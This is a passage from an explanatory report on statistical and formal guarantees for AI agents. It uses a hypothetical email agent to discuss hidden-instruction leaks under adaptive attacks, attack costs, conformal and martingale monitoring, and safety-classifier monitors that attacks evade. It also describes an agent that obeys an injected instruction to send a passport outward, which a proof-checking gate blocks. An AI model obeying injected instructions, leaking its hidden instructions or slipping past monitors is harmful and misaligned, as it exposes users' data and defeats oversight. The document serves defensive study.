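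Each defence leaked little or nothing for many rounds and then suddenly revealed the secrets. After 25 rounds, the last defence in the table had leaked only minor fragments, in 0.4% of attempts. An evaluator who stopped there would have seen an almost perfect record over 250 attempts and no sign that a serious leak was coming. The attacker changed its prompts in response to earlier results, so the early attempts weren't a random sample of the later ones.

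The defence that held was a filter on the model's output, which uses ordinary code to block any reply that shares certain text with the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the filter, alone or combined with the other defences, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. When they removed the filter from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused minor leaks.

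The zero is less informative than it looks, because the scoring system counted a leak only if a reply contained matching text, and the filter used nearly the same test to block replies. The paper acknowledges that both could have missed a secret that the model encoded or paraphrased.

There is still good reason to trust the filter to block exact copies of a secret. A persuasive prompt can change what the model writes, but it can't change how the filter compares text. If the code works and every reply passes through it, no exact copy can reach the user. This follows from the filter's design and doesn't depend on how many attacks have failed.

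### Comparing systems and pricing attacks

Measured ASRs can help people choose between systems. In the competition, the models' ranking stayed largely stable even as people kept inventing new attacks. The ranking was also broadly similar when Dziemian and colleagues ran one fixed set of successful attacks on every model. In Kurakin and colleagues' study, Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant target for every attacker, and the models with public weights were among the least resistant.

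Small differences in ASR are less reliable because they can reverse when the attacker changes. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted slightly more attacks than Gemini 3.8 Flash when the attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash, but slightly fewer when it was Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 4 Argon. The email company could reasonably choose a model with a much lower ASR in the same test, but a gap of a few points wouldn't justify paying more.

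An adaptive test can also estimate how much an attack would cost. If Deep and colleagues' prompts cost one cent each, breaking the five failed defences would have cost between about $4 and $28. That wouldn't deter an attacker who expects to sell a payroll file for thousands of dollars. These estimates are rough because the paper reports only one long run for each defence, and another run might have ended much sooner or later.

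Detection may limit the attacker more than money does. Sending 2,770 strange messages to the live email agent may alert the company before one works, but practising on a copy won't. Measuring an attack's difficulty in attempts is therefore useful only if the company knows where the attacker can make them.

Nasr and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, under which a defence isn't secure in the way cryptography is if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of ordinary processors for a day. Breaking good cryptography would take more computation than any existing technology can provide. None of the attacks measured here would cost anywhere near as much as that, but a company may still benefit from making an attack cost more than it is worth.

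An attacker usually spends the most on the first success, and can then send the same text to other users of the same agent for almost nothing. In the competition, 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. If a defence costs $10,000 to break and the attack then works on 10,000 people, the attacker has spent $1 per victim.

The price of a successful attack also falls as attackers get access to better models. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance stayed the same throughout Kurakin and colleagues' study, but switching to a stronger attacking model raised the number of scenarios broken within 150 attempts from 0 to 13. A price measured before launch can therefore overstate the true price within months, even if the company's agent and its mail stay the same.

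## Guarantees built for shift or attack and what each gives up

A measured attack success rate describes only the attackers in the test. Some guarantees hold for any sequence of inputs, or for every attack up to a certain size, but they need either a different assumption or a weaker conclusion.

### Coverage over the long run

Ordinary conformal prediction sets its threshold once, so it can lose coverage when the mail changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every answer instead. Let α be the target miss rate, here 10%. In round t, their method builds its prediction set as if the target were αₜ. The company then learns the correct answer. If the set missed it, errₜ is 1, and otherwise errₜ is 0. The next level is

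αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a step size. If γ is 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.1 points, which makes the next set smaller.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches α on any sequence of data. The proof has two steps:

1. The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it drops below zero, the set includes every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level can't overshoot by more than that.

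2. Add up the updates over T rounds. The levels in between cancel (the sum "telescopes"), which leaves: last level − first level = γ × (αT − number of misses). Dividing by γT shows that the gap between the share of misses and α is the distance between the first and last levels, divided by γT. By step 1, this is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With a first level of 10% and a step of 0.01, the gap after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.91/100, or 0.91 percentage points. After 1,000 rounds the bound is still 9.1 points, so the theorem gives little assurance early on.

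The proof uses no probability, so the bound holds even if an attacker writes every email after seeing the current threshold. But it requires someone to find out after each round whether the set was right. This is easy in Gibbs and Candès' main example, predicting how much stock prices will swing, because the actual prices are soon known. The predictions for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis without adaptation, while the adaptive version stayed close to its 90% target. The email company would need a person to check every message, which removes most of the reason for having an agent.

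### Where the permitted errors fall

A system can meet a long-run target without being useful. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) prove in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that prediction sets that are always either empty or all-inclusive can have exactly the right long-run coverage. For example, the email agent could list every category for nine of every ten emails and none for the tenth. Its coverage would be exactly 90%, but the sets would give no information about any email.

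Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish between how far average coverage is from the target and the average size of the individual gaps. In this example, coverage is 10 points too high nine times out of ten and 90 points too low the tenth time, so average coverage is exactly on target but the average gap is 18 points.

An attacker can also choose when the misses happen. Suppose the level starts at 10% and the attacker sends 800 very easy emails. The agent gets them all right, and the level climbs 0.1 points each time to reach 90%, which makes the prediction sets very small. If the attacker then switches to misleading emails, about 100 misses in a row bring the level back to zero. The miss rate over the 900 emails is 11.1%, well within the theorem's bound. A company that lets the agent act alone when its sets are small would be most exposed at the start of that run.

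Even without this preparation, a 10% miss rate allows 1,000 misses in 10,000 emails, and the theorem doesn't limit which emails they are. If 100 of the emails contain injections, the agent could get all 100 wrong and still meet its target.

The guarantee also has a drawback when the mail hasn't changed, because the adaptive method has to keep widening and narrowing its sets to hold the total number of misses close to the target. With a step of 0.01 and a first level of 10%, the total is never more than 11 misses above the target or 91 below it, however long the method runs. By comparison, an ideal predictor with exactly a 10% chance of missing on each independent email would have a standard deviation of 30 misses over 10,000 emails and 300 over a million.

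Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, determine when enforcing long-run coverage must worsen performance on i.i.d. data. They consider rules requiring the miss rate to stay within about T^(−β) of the target on every sequence, where a larger β is stricter. If β is at most 1/2, the rule leaves room for ordinary chance variation, so one algorithm can satisfy it on every sequence and still do about as well as ordinary conformal prediction on i.i.d. data. If β is above 1/2, the total error in coverage on i.i.d. data must grow at least as fast as T^β, instead of √T. The adaptive method with a fixed step has β = 1, the strictest case. Gui and colleagues' algorithm uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the running total of misses is about to break the rule.

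Liang and colleagues instead aim for coverage close to 90% in every round, given everything that has happened so far. Their method recalibrates when recent misses differ from 10% by more than chance would explain. If the mail changes abruptly N times, the coverage gaps add up to roughly √((N + 1)T) over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, and no comparable method can do much better. With three changes in 10,000 rounds, the average gap is about 2 percentage points. But the theorem assumes that the emails are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who reacts to earlier answers. Its constants are also so conservative that, with a 90% target, the method would need thousands of misses in a row to declare a change, so a company would need to choose its own settings.

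### Attacks of limited size

If an attacker can make only small changes to an input, a defender can sometimes prove that none of them will alter the system's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) does this for image classifiers of any size. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and labels the result with an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier. The "smoothed" classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give to such noisy copies.

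Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and suppose p is above 1/2. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every image within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96. If the defender also knows that the second most common label has probability at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

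The proof is based on the worst possible base classifier. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among base classifiers that give the top label with probability p before the move, the worst case has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. After the move, it gives the top label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This stays above 1/2 as long as |δ| is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the theorem needs no assumptions about the network. No one can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond R.

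Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier gives the same label to all of 1,000 noisy copies. The calculation that gave the email agent a 0.3% bound now gives 95% confidence that p is at least 99.7%. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, so R is about 1.37. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, R rises only to about 2.0. A distance of 1 allows a change of one pixel by the maximum of 255 brightness levels, or of 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

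The same calculation is much safer here than in the email test. The defender draws the 1,000 noise samples with a random number generator, so they are independent and identically distributed by construction. The attacker can choose the image but not the noise, and adapting doesn't help because the theorem covers every change smaller than R at once. The defender must instead assume that the attacker can't make a larger change.

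Cohen and colleagues measured how often the smoothed classifier was both right and provably stable on ImageNet:

| Size of change | Right and provably stable | Right with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Withstanding larger changes requires more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. The certificate for a single image guarantees that the label won't change, but not that it is right. The percentages in the table are averages over test images, so they apply to future images only under the usual sampling assumptions.

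Size limits suit some threats better than others. A person who writes a whole email isn't making a small change to an existing one, so R has no natural value for the email agent.

#### Calibrating under attack

Conformal prediction can also allow for a limited attacker. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) attack the calibration inputs before computing the threshold. If the real attacker uses the same method at the same strength, the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable again, so the rank argument applies.

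The defender doesn't know how strong the real attack will be. Qian and Xing prove that coverage rises with the strength of the attack used in calibration, so calibrating against too strong an attack makes the prediction sets larger than necessary, while calibrating against too weak an attack leaves coverage below the target. They suggest accepting a band around the target, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%. Coverage then stays within the band over a continuous range of real attack strengths. A stronger calibration attack moves this range upwards but doesn't widen it. The range's width depends on the size of the band and on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to small changes in the input.

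In Qian and Xing's experiments, the calibration attack and the test attack both took a single step in the direction that most increased the model's error. An attacker who searched longer could do more damage with changes of the same size. As with Hu and Su's recalibration against peer pressure, the defender has to know what kind of attack to expect.

### Refusing to answer

Many real attackers make large, obvious changes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of people who got explicit images past online filters by, for example, covering part of the picture with a large coloured rectangle. The paper therefore allows the attacker to submit any inputs, but lets the system refuse to answer some of them.

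Their method starts with a class of possible rules, one of which is correct, and works like this for the email company:

1. Train an ordinary rule h on labelled emails.

2. Collect a batch of new, unlabelled emails. The attacker may have chosen all of them with full knowledge of h.

3. Search the class for another rule c that agrees with h on the labelled emails but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. Refuse to answer any email on which c and h disagree.

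4. Repeat step 3 until no such rule is left.

Suppose the company requires approval for refunds of $250 or more. Its labelled data include only requests below $100, which need no approval, and requests above $500, which do. The trained rule, h, puts the cutoff at $300. An attacker notices and sends 200 requests for $290. A rule with a cutoff of $200 fits the labelled data equally well but disagrees with h about all 200 requests, so the system refuses to decide on anything from $200 up to $300.

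When the search ends, h can be wrong about only a few of the new emails it still answers. The correct rule is in the class and agrees with h on the labelled emails. If h were wrong about many of the new emails it still answers, the correct rule would be a candidate for c, and the search would have continued. The system also refuses few ordinary emails, because each c agrees with h on emails like those in the training data.

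For a class with VC dimension d and n emails of each kind, the error rate on the new emails and the share of ordinary mail refused are both at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. Even if d is 1, getting both below 0.3% would take more than 100,000 emails of each kind.

#### Why the system needs the new inputs first

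If the company decides in advance which emails to refuse, an attacker needs to find only one accepted email that the classifier gets wrong, and can repeat it until it makes up most of the mail. This is true of any fixed classifier that makes even one such error. The company can detect the attack only by looking at the whole batch of 200, because a single request for $290 looks ordinary.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters by repeating the classifier's mistakes many times in the test set. The simplest version of their method was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of the letters it refused were the attacker's. It also mostly refused capital letters when the training data contained only lower-case ones.

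Waiting for a batch doesn't suit an agent that replies to each email immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a company could run the method later, for example by checking each day's images and removing offensive ones. This would help with an image still online, but not with a payroll file the agent has already sent.

#### Forcing refusals

The theorem limits the refusal rate only on mail like the training data. On new mail, the rate can be higher by up to the total variation distance between the training and new distributions. If half of the mail comes from an attacker and looks nothing like the training data, the system may refuse that half. If a person handles every refused email, the attacker can keep that person too busy to deal with real customers. The system still refuses little ordinary mail, so the theorem protects customers as a group, but a customer who really is owed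 $290 will have to wait.

The guarantee also requires the correct answers to follow a fixed rule from a known, fairly simple class. Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly exclude a change in the law about which images are illegal, which would be like the company shortening its refund period. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both old and new inputs, the combined rate of errors and refusals can't in general be kept below a level proportional to √η. If η is 1%, that combined rate could be around 10%.

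### Testing for a shift before trusting the classifier

A system can also check a whole batch and refuse to give any guarantee if the batch looks too different from the training data. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study algorithms that take labelled training data and unlabelled new data, and either reject the new data or accept them and return a classifier. They require two properties:

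- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, then with high probability the classifier's error rate on the new data is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm accepts with high probability.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. But completeness applies only when there is no shift, so the algorithm may reject even when the shift is harmless.

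One of these tests compares moments, which are averages of products of input features. If the features are word counts, one moment might be the average of the count of "refund" times the count of "urgent". The algorithm rejects if any moment up to degree k differs too much between the training data and the new data. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier.

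The test works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If two polynomials are close on average on the training data and the relevant moments match, they are also close on the new data. The guarantee therefore extends to any rule that lies between two polynomials that are close on average on the training data. The company can compare moments instead of full distributions, because comparing full distributions would take far too much data. Even so, 100 features have about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4.

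Klivans and colleagues assume nothing about the new inputs, but most of their results require the training inputs to follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. For some classes of rules, they prove that any such algorithm takes time exponential in the number of features, although faster algorithms exist without shift. In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to small neural networks that predict numbers. They assume less about the training data, mainly that extreme inputs are rare. They still assume a limit on how extreme the correct answers can be, including those for the new data, and prove that some such limit is necessary.

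If no rule in the class is perfect on both the old and the new data, the error bound also includes a multiple of λ, the quantity in Ben-David and colleagues' bound that depends on the new data's correct answers. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this term. In the refund example, the incoming emails look the same after the change, so the test accepts them, and the guarantee remains true only because it includes λ.

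An attacker can also get around the test by sending ordinary emails until the company accepts the batch. The guarantee covers only the distribution that produced that batch.

### Betting against exchangeability

When mail arrives continuously, the company can test exchangeability after every email. Vovk and colleagues developed a method for this in 2003, and *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) explains it as a betting game. A player starts with a capital of 1 and bets on a sequence of events without ever risking bankruptcy. If the data are exchangeable, every bet is fair, so a large capital is evidence that the data aren't exchangeable.

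The bets are on conformal p-values. The p-value of a new email is roughly the share of emails so far, including the new one, that are at least as unusual as it is. If the emails are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Successive p-values are also independent, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain. The player bets that small p-values will be more common than they would be if the emails were exchangeable. One such bet multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p, which is 5 when p is 0.01 and 0.5 when p is 1. The multiplier averages exactly 1 over all values of p, so the bet is fair.

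The player can't improve the test by betting on the emails themselves. According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), any martingale that uses the full data and is fair under exchangeability stays constant, so it can never provide evidence against exchangeability. Because the p-values contain less information, the player can place bets on them that are fair under exchangeability but can win when exchangeability fails.

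Jean Ville's inequality from 1939 limits false alarms. Suppose the player stops as soon as the capital reaches 20. Because every bet is fair, the expected capital at that point is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The company can therefore check after every email for as long as it likes, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. A test designed for a single fixed sample doesn't allow repeated checking.

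Ville's inequality doesn't limit the chance of missing a change. Low capital may mean that the emails are exchangeable or the player is making the wrong bets. An attacker who knows how the company measures unusualness can write injections that look ordinary by that measure.

The test can also be slow. The player's capital tends to shrink when the data are exchangeable, which *Retrain or not retrain* describes as the ideal case. With the bet above, 1,000 ordinary emails typically reduce the capital to about 10⁻⁸⁴. If every later email is more unusual than all of the ordinary ones, it then takes roughly 150 of them for the capital to reach 20. Practical monitors avoid this delay by restarting the bets or running many at once, but each restart creates another chance of a false alarm, so the 5% bound no longer covers an unlimited stream.

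### When the monitor's own premise fails

A false-alarm guarantee depends on what the data look like when nothing has gone wrong. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied systems that forecast the next 96 steps, update themselves as results arrive, and use their own errors to detect trouble. Forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are strongly correlated and not exchangeable, even when the underlying process never changes.

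In a simulation with no harmful change and a perfect forecasting model, the test raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh target values, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when consecutive forecasts shared values. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the guarantee. On real data such as weather and electricity use, the test raised an alarm in all 180 runs, compared with at most 9 expected under exchangeability. Some of those alarms may reflect real changes, but the errors were also strongly dependent. The email company could have a similar problem if it scored whole conversations, since each reply quotes the messages before it.

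Han and colleagues also found that adaptation can hide a lasting change from a system's own monitor. Their forecasting system adapted to such a change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal. The errors of an unadapted copy stayed high, which gave a much clearer signal. Adaptive conformal inference could hide a change in the same way, because it brings the miss rate back towards 10% after the mail changes. A company that watches only the miss rate may not notice that the prediction sets have become much larger.

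### Alarms that come after the attack

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor on four language-model safety classifiers. The monitor compared a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores for incoming prompts with its scores for harmless prompts and raised an alarm if the distributions differed too much. In 86.8% of 800 tests, it raised an alarm only after the prompts changed and raised none on a separate stream with no change. With 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. The test was fairly easy because most of the new prompts were harmful and the earlier ones were not.

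The monitor did much worse when an attack had fooled the classifier. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with added text that made one classifier rate them as safe. That classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the prompts scored as low as harmless ones. A monitor on a different classifier, which the attack hadn't targeted, raised an alarm in 14 of the 40 runs. Twenty-two prompts are too few to estimate a general detection rate, but the result shows why a company shouldn't rely on a classifier's scores to reveal attacks on that classifier.

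Mixing harmless prompts from several sources, including coding and creative writing, also raised one classifier's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4% in Leong's tests. Gradual attacks are also hard to catch. In a simulation, the monitor reliably detected the change only when about a fifth of the traffic was harmful. A method that adds up small deviations over time could detect a harmful share of 4%, but only after about 930 prompts, of which roughly 37 were harmful.

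Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, try to detect when attackers start using a new method. For each prompt, their detector computes a conformal p-value for every known attack method. It averages the evidence against each method over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if no known method fits for three steps in a row. Their bound on false alarms assumes that the prompts from one method are i.i.d. After a switch, 12 prompts must arrive before the decision depends only on prompts from the new method. If the attacker switches again sooner, the guarantee doesn't apply.

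In tests with about 500 prompts from a new attack method, the ten-prompt detector raised an alarm in 45.8% of streams, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream did so in 64.8%. New methods that resembled a known one were much harder to detect. The detectors still helped when Qian and colleagues added them to existing safeguards and sent every prompt after an alarm to stricter review. One safeguard alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that originally worked. It blocked 47.1% with the ten-prompt detector and 49.7% with the cumulative one, assuming that the review stops the harmful response.

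These detectors need a run of suspicious inputs before they can raise an alarm. A skilled attacker might succeed sooner, with an attack as reliable as Rehberger's on Claude Code. An alarm after the first success can still protect later victims of the same attack.

### The exchanges side by side

The table shows what each method no longer assumes, what it assumes instead, and how its claim is weaker than an ordinary bound.

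| Method | Assumption dropped | Premise added | Claim weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | Past and future data are exchangeable | Someone learns after each round whether the set was right | Coverage holds only as a long-run average |
| Randomized smoothing | Nobody alters the input | Any alteration is smaller than a stated size | The answer won't change, but it may be wrong |
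| Conformal prediction calibrated under attack | Nobody alters the new inputs | The attacker uses the expected method at roughly the expected strength | Coverage stays within a band around the target |
| Selective learning with refusals | New inputs resemble the training data | The correct rule is in a known class and doesn't change, and the system has the new inputs before it answers | Few answers are wrong, but the system may refuse many new inputs |
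| Testable learning | New inputs resemble the training data | The training data are well behaved, and one rule works on both old and new data | There is no guarantee if the test rejects |
| Martingale tests | The company takes exchangeability for granted | The data are exchangeable when nothing is wrong | False alarms are rare, but the test may miss a change or detect it late |

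## Whether statistical and formal guarantees differ in degree or in kind

Every method that drops one assumption about the email agent's mail adds another. Proofs rest on assumptions too. A developer who proves something about the agent relies on a model of its software, which may be wrong. On one view, a proof therefore differs from a test only in having better assumptions. On another, it gives a different kind of assurance, which no amount of testing could provide.

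### The argument for degree

Suppose the company forbids its agent to email outsiders. The agent may write to staff and draft replies to customers, but a person has to send those replies. The company could support the claim that the agent obeys in two ways, each with the form "if these premises hold, then this follows":

- By testing: if the test emails are independent, the reviewer scores them correctly, and later emails come from the same distribution, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of incoming emails make the agent write to an outsider.
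- By proof: if the mail software behaves as its model describes, and every message passes through the proved check, then the agent never writes to an outsider.

Both guarantees follow mathematically from their premises. A computer could check the derivation of the 0.3% bound just as it checks a proof about software. The remaining doubt is about the premises, and the company can reduce it only with evidence, for example by reading samples of mail or inspecting the mail server. On this argument, the two guarantees differ only in how much their premises assume and how good the evidence for those premises is.

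A proof can be less trustworthy than a test. We can compare them roughly by adding the doubt about the premises to the doubt that remains if the premises hold. If the company is 90% sure of the proof's premises, the total doubt is 10%. If it is 99% sure of the premises of a test with 95% confidence, the total is about 1% plus 5%, or 6%. The test supports a weaker claim, but the company has more reason to believe it. The 5% isn't fixed, since the same 1,000 passes also give a bound of 0.69% at 99.9% confidence.

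The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, supports this view. It describes formal verification as a special case of quantitative assurance, one that gives a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It also acknowledges that methods available in 2025 couldn't give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. Participants in the NSF workshop warned that systems can fail when the assumptions behind their models are false, and wanted developers to state those assumptions.

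The assumptions behind formal proofs sometimes fail in practice. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. The bugs violated the proofs' assumptions, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code.

A specification can also be wrong. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 despite having plenty of fuel in its other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used commands from whichever one it rated healthier, but a fault in that computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the problem to requirements that misdefined what made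 a computer healthy. Even a correct proof that the software met those requirements would not have prevented the loss of power.

### Why a failure rate of zero isn't a proof

The argument that statistical and formal guarantees differ only in degree is based on a comparison of their premises, but their conclusions also differ. A proof is not equivalent to a failure rate of zero, so it is not simply the end of the statistical scale.

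A failure rate is an average under some distribution P, so it is zero whenever the emails that cause failures have probability zero under P. Suppose an agent writes to outsiders only after reading one particular text that no customer would ever send. Its failure rate on customer mail is zero, but the formal claim that no email can make it write to outsiders is false.

To match a proof about a set S of emails, the failure rate would have to be zero under every distribution on S, including those that put all their weight on a single email:

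- Statistical: for one distribution P, Pr(the agent fails on x) ≤ ε.
- Formal: for every distribution on S, Pr(the agent fails on x) = 0.

More testing doesn't turn a statistical guarantee into a formal one, because the bound on the failure rate never reaches zero and applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. The exception is when the set of emails S is small enough to test completely. If a deterministic agent passes on every email in S, the tests prove the formal guarantee for S.

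The *Singapore Consensus* calls formal verification a special case of quantitative assurance. This is right only if quantitative assurance includes claims about every possible distribution, and a bound from a test set is not such a claim.

### What attackers are free to do

This difference matters most when somebody chooses the emails. Anyone can write to the company and say whatever they like, so choosing inputs is part of an attacker's ordinary freedom. That freedom alone can break exchangeability. A formal guarantee covers every email in S, so an attacker can choose any of them without affecting its premises. This is the main objection to the argument for degree, and its force depends on which premises we compare:

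- Correct scoring corresponds to a correct specification. A reviewer can overlook a leak, and the author of a specification can forget to forbid one.
- Both guarantees need the system to stay the same. A software update can invalidate a test result, and it can also replace the code that a developer proved correct.
- The test needs later mail to follow the same distribution, while the proof needs a model that includes everything that can happen. The proof's premise is weaker in one respect, because it doesn't matter how often each thing happens. Opening an office in Brazil changes the distribution of the mail, but S can include Portuguese emails from the start.
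- The test needs independent emails that nobody chose in response to the agent. The proof has no corresponding premise about emails in S.

The first two comparisons support the argument for degree, and the last supports the objection, which also applies to Levy and Perl's proposed certificate.

Someone who thinks the guarantees differ only in degree can reply that formal proofs also assume limits on what attackers can do. A proof about the mail tool assumes that no intruder controls the tool's computer. An attacker who steals the mail server's password can send anything to anyone, and the proof, though still valid, no longer describes what is happening.

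Cryptography has similar limits. A typical security proof for digital signatures shows that anyone who could forge a signature could solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible. The attacker may request signatures on any messages, choosing each message after seeing the previous signature. But the proof assumes a limit on the attacker's computing power, and nobody has proved that the mathematical problem is hard. The conclusion also allows a tiny probability of forgery. The guarantee therefore combines a proof against an adaptive attacker with a probability and an unproved assumption. Randomized smoothing is also a mixture, because it covers every change to an input below a certain size but estimates that size from random samples.

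Some purely statistical guarantees, such as the bound from a random review of the agent's finished work, also hold when an attacker chooses the inputs. The objection is therefore valid for bounds from test sets but not for statistical guarantees in general. For any guarantee, it is more useful to ask whether its premises rule out something an attacker can easily do.

### A detector and a rule

The company could use either a detector or a rule to enforce its ban on emailing outsiders. The detector is a classifier that reads incoming mail and holds back any message that seems to tell the agent to write to an outsider. In testing, it catches all 1,000 sample attacks, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on its miss rate.

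The rule is that the mail tool sends a message only if the recipient is on a list of staff addresses. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe a system that could enforce it:

1. The company writes a formal contract, which states what must always be true, and a model of what each tool can do. In the model of the mail tool, sending a document to a recipient may disclose all, part or none of it to that recipient, and nothing to anyone else.

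2. When the agent wants to use a tool, it submits a request with a proof that the contract will hold whatever the tool does within its model.

3. A program called the Airlock works out for itself what the agent needs to prove. It checks the proof and carries out the request only if the proof is correct.

To use the mail tool, the agent has to prove only that the contract allows this document to go to this recipient. In one of Ciliberto and colleagues' examples, an agent arranging a trip reads an injected message telling it to send a passport to an unapproved address. The agent obeys, but the Airlock rejects the request without having to recognise the message as an attack, because no correct proof exists.

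Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's protection holds for every agent, including a malicious one, under seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions. An ordinary permission check would work about as well for a simple list of addresses, but proofs are more useful for conditions such as a total budget, where the safety of one payment depends on earlier payments and possible fees.

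The detector's bound has these premises:

| Premise | Who can make it false | Would the company notice? | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later attacks resemble the test attacks | Any outsider who writes a new kind of attack | Seldom, since a missed attack looks like ordinary mail | Weakens if attacks change slowly, collapses if an attacker finds one that always works |
| The test attacks are independent | Testers who reuse a few tricks | Yes, if someone sorts the attacks by trick | Weakens as the effective sample shrinks |
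| The scoring is correct | A careless reviewer or a poor automatic judge | Yes, if someone rechecks enough results | Weakens as the share of overlooked failures grows |
| The detector stays the same | The company or its provider | Only if the provider announces changes | Unknown until the company tests again |

The rule has different ones:

| Premise | Who can make it false | Would the company notice? | Effect on the guarantee |
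|---|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only correct proofs | Its developers, through a bug | Only if someone finds the bug | Lapses for requests that exploit the bug |
| The model covers everything the mail software does | An administrator who turns on forwarding to an outside address | Yes, from the server's settings | Lapses for forwarded mail |
| Every message goes through the check | An employee who gives the agent a second mail tool, or an intruder with the password | Probably, from access logs | Lapses completely |
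| Every listed address belongs to staff | An administrator who forgets to remove a former employee | At the next review of the list | Lapses for that address |
| The rule forbids what the company wants to prevent | Whoever wrote the rule | Perhaps only after a leak by another route | Still true, but doesn't prevent the leak |

An outsider can break the detector's main premise with text alone, while breaking one of the rule's premises takes a software bug, an employee's mistake or an intrusion. A skilled attacker may manage one of these, for example by persuading an administrator to add an address to the list, so the rule's advantage is partly that its premises take more effort to break. Anthropic made a similar distinction between auto mode's classifier and operating-system isolation.

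The company can also check the rule's premises more easily than the detector's. Most of the rule's premises concern the company's own settings, lists and passwords, which it can inspect today. The detector's main premise concerns what strangers will write next month, which the company cannot inspect yet.

Statistical and formal guarantees can both weaken slightly or fail completely, depending on which premise fails. If the total variation distance between test attacks and later ones is 1 percentage point, the bound on the detector's miss rate rises from 0.3% to 1.3%. But an attacker who finds one message that the detector always misses can succeed every time. A proof provides no similar adjustment when its model is slightly wrong, but the resulting exposure can still be small. For example, a forgotten address on the staff list exposes the company only to one former employee.

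Ciliberto and colleagues recommend arranging a proof's premises in a tree, so that a company can see which conclusions depend on a premise that has failed. The parties can prove each premise from more specific ones, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk with testing or monitoring, or accept the risk. Testing therefore provides some of the evidence for a formal guarantee, which supports the argument that statistical and formal guarantees differ in degree. Ciliberto and colleagues also state that a proof can't show that a model fits the world.

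Their comparison with other defences supports the opposite view. They describe the resistance of prompts and learned monitors to attack as empirical, but say that an enforced policy binds even a malicious agent. The two positions are consistent because the first is about the evidence for a proof's premises and the second is about which agents its conclusion covers.

The detector is still needed because the rule can't stop an injection from making the agent misfile an invoice or write something false in a draft reply.

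### The probability that a system is perfect

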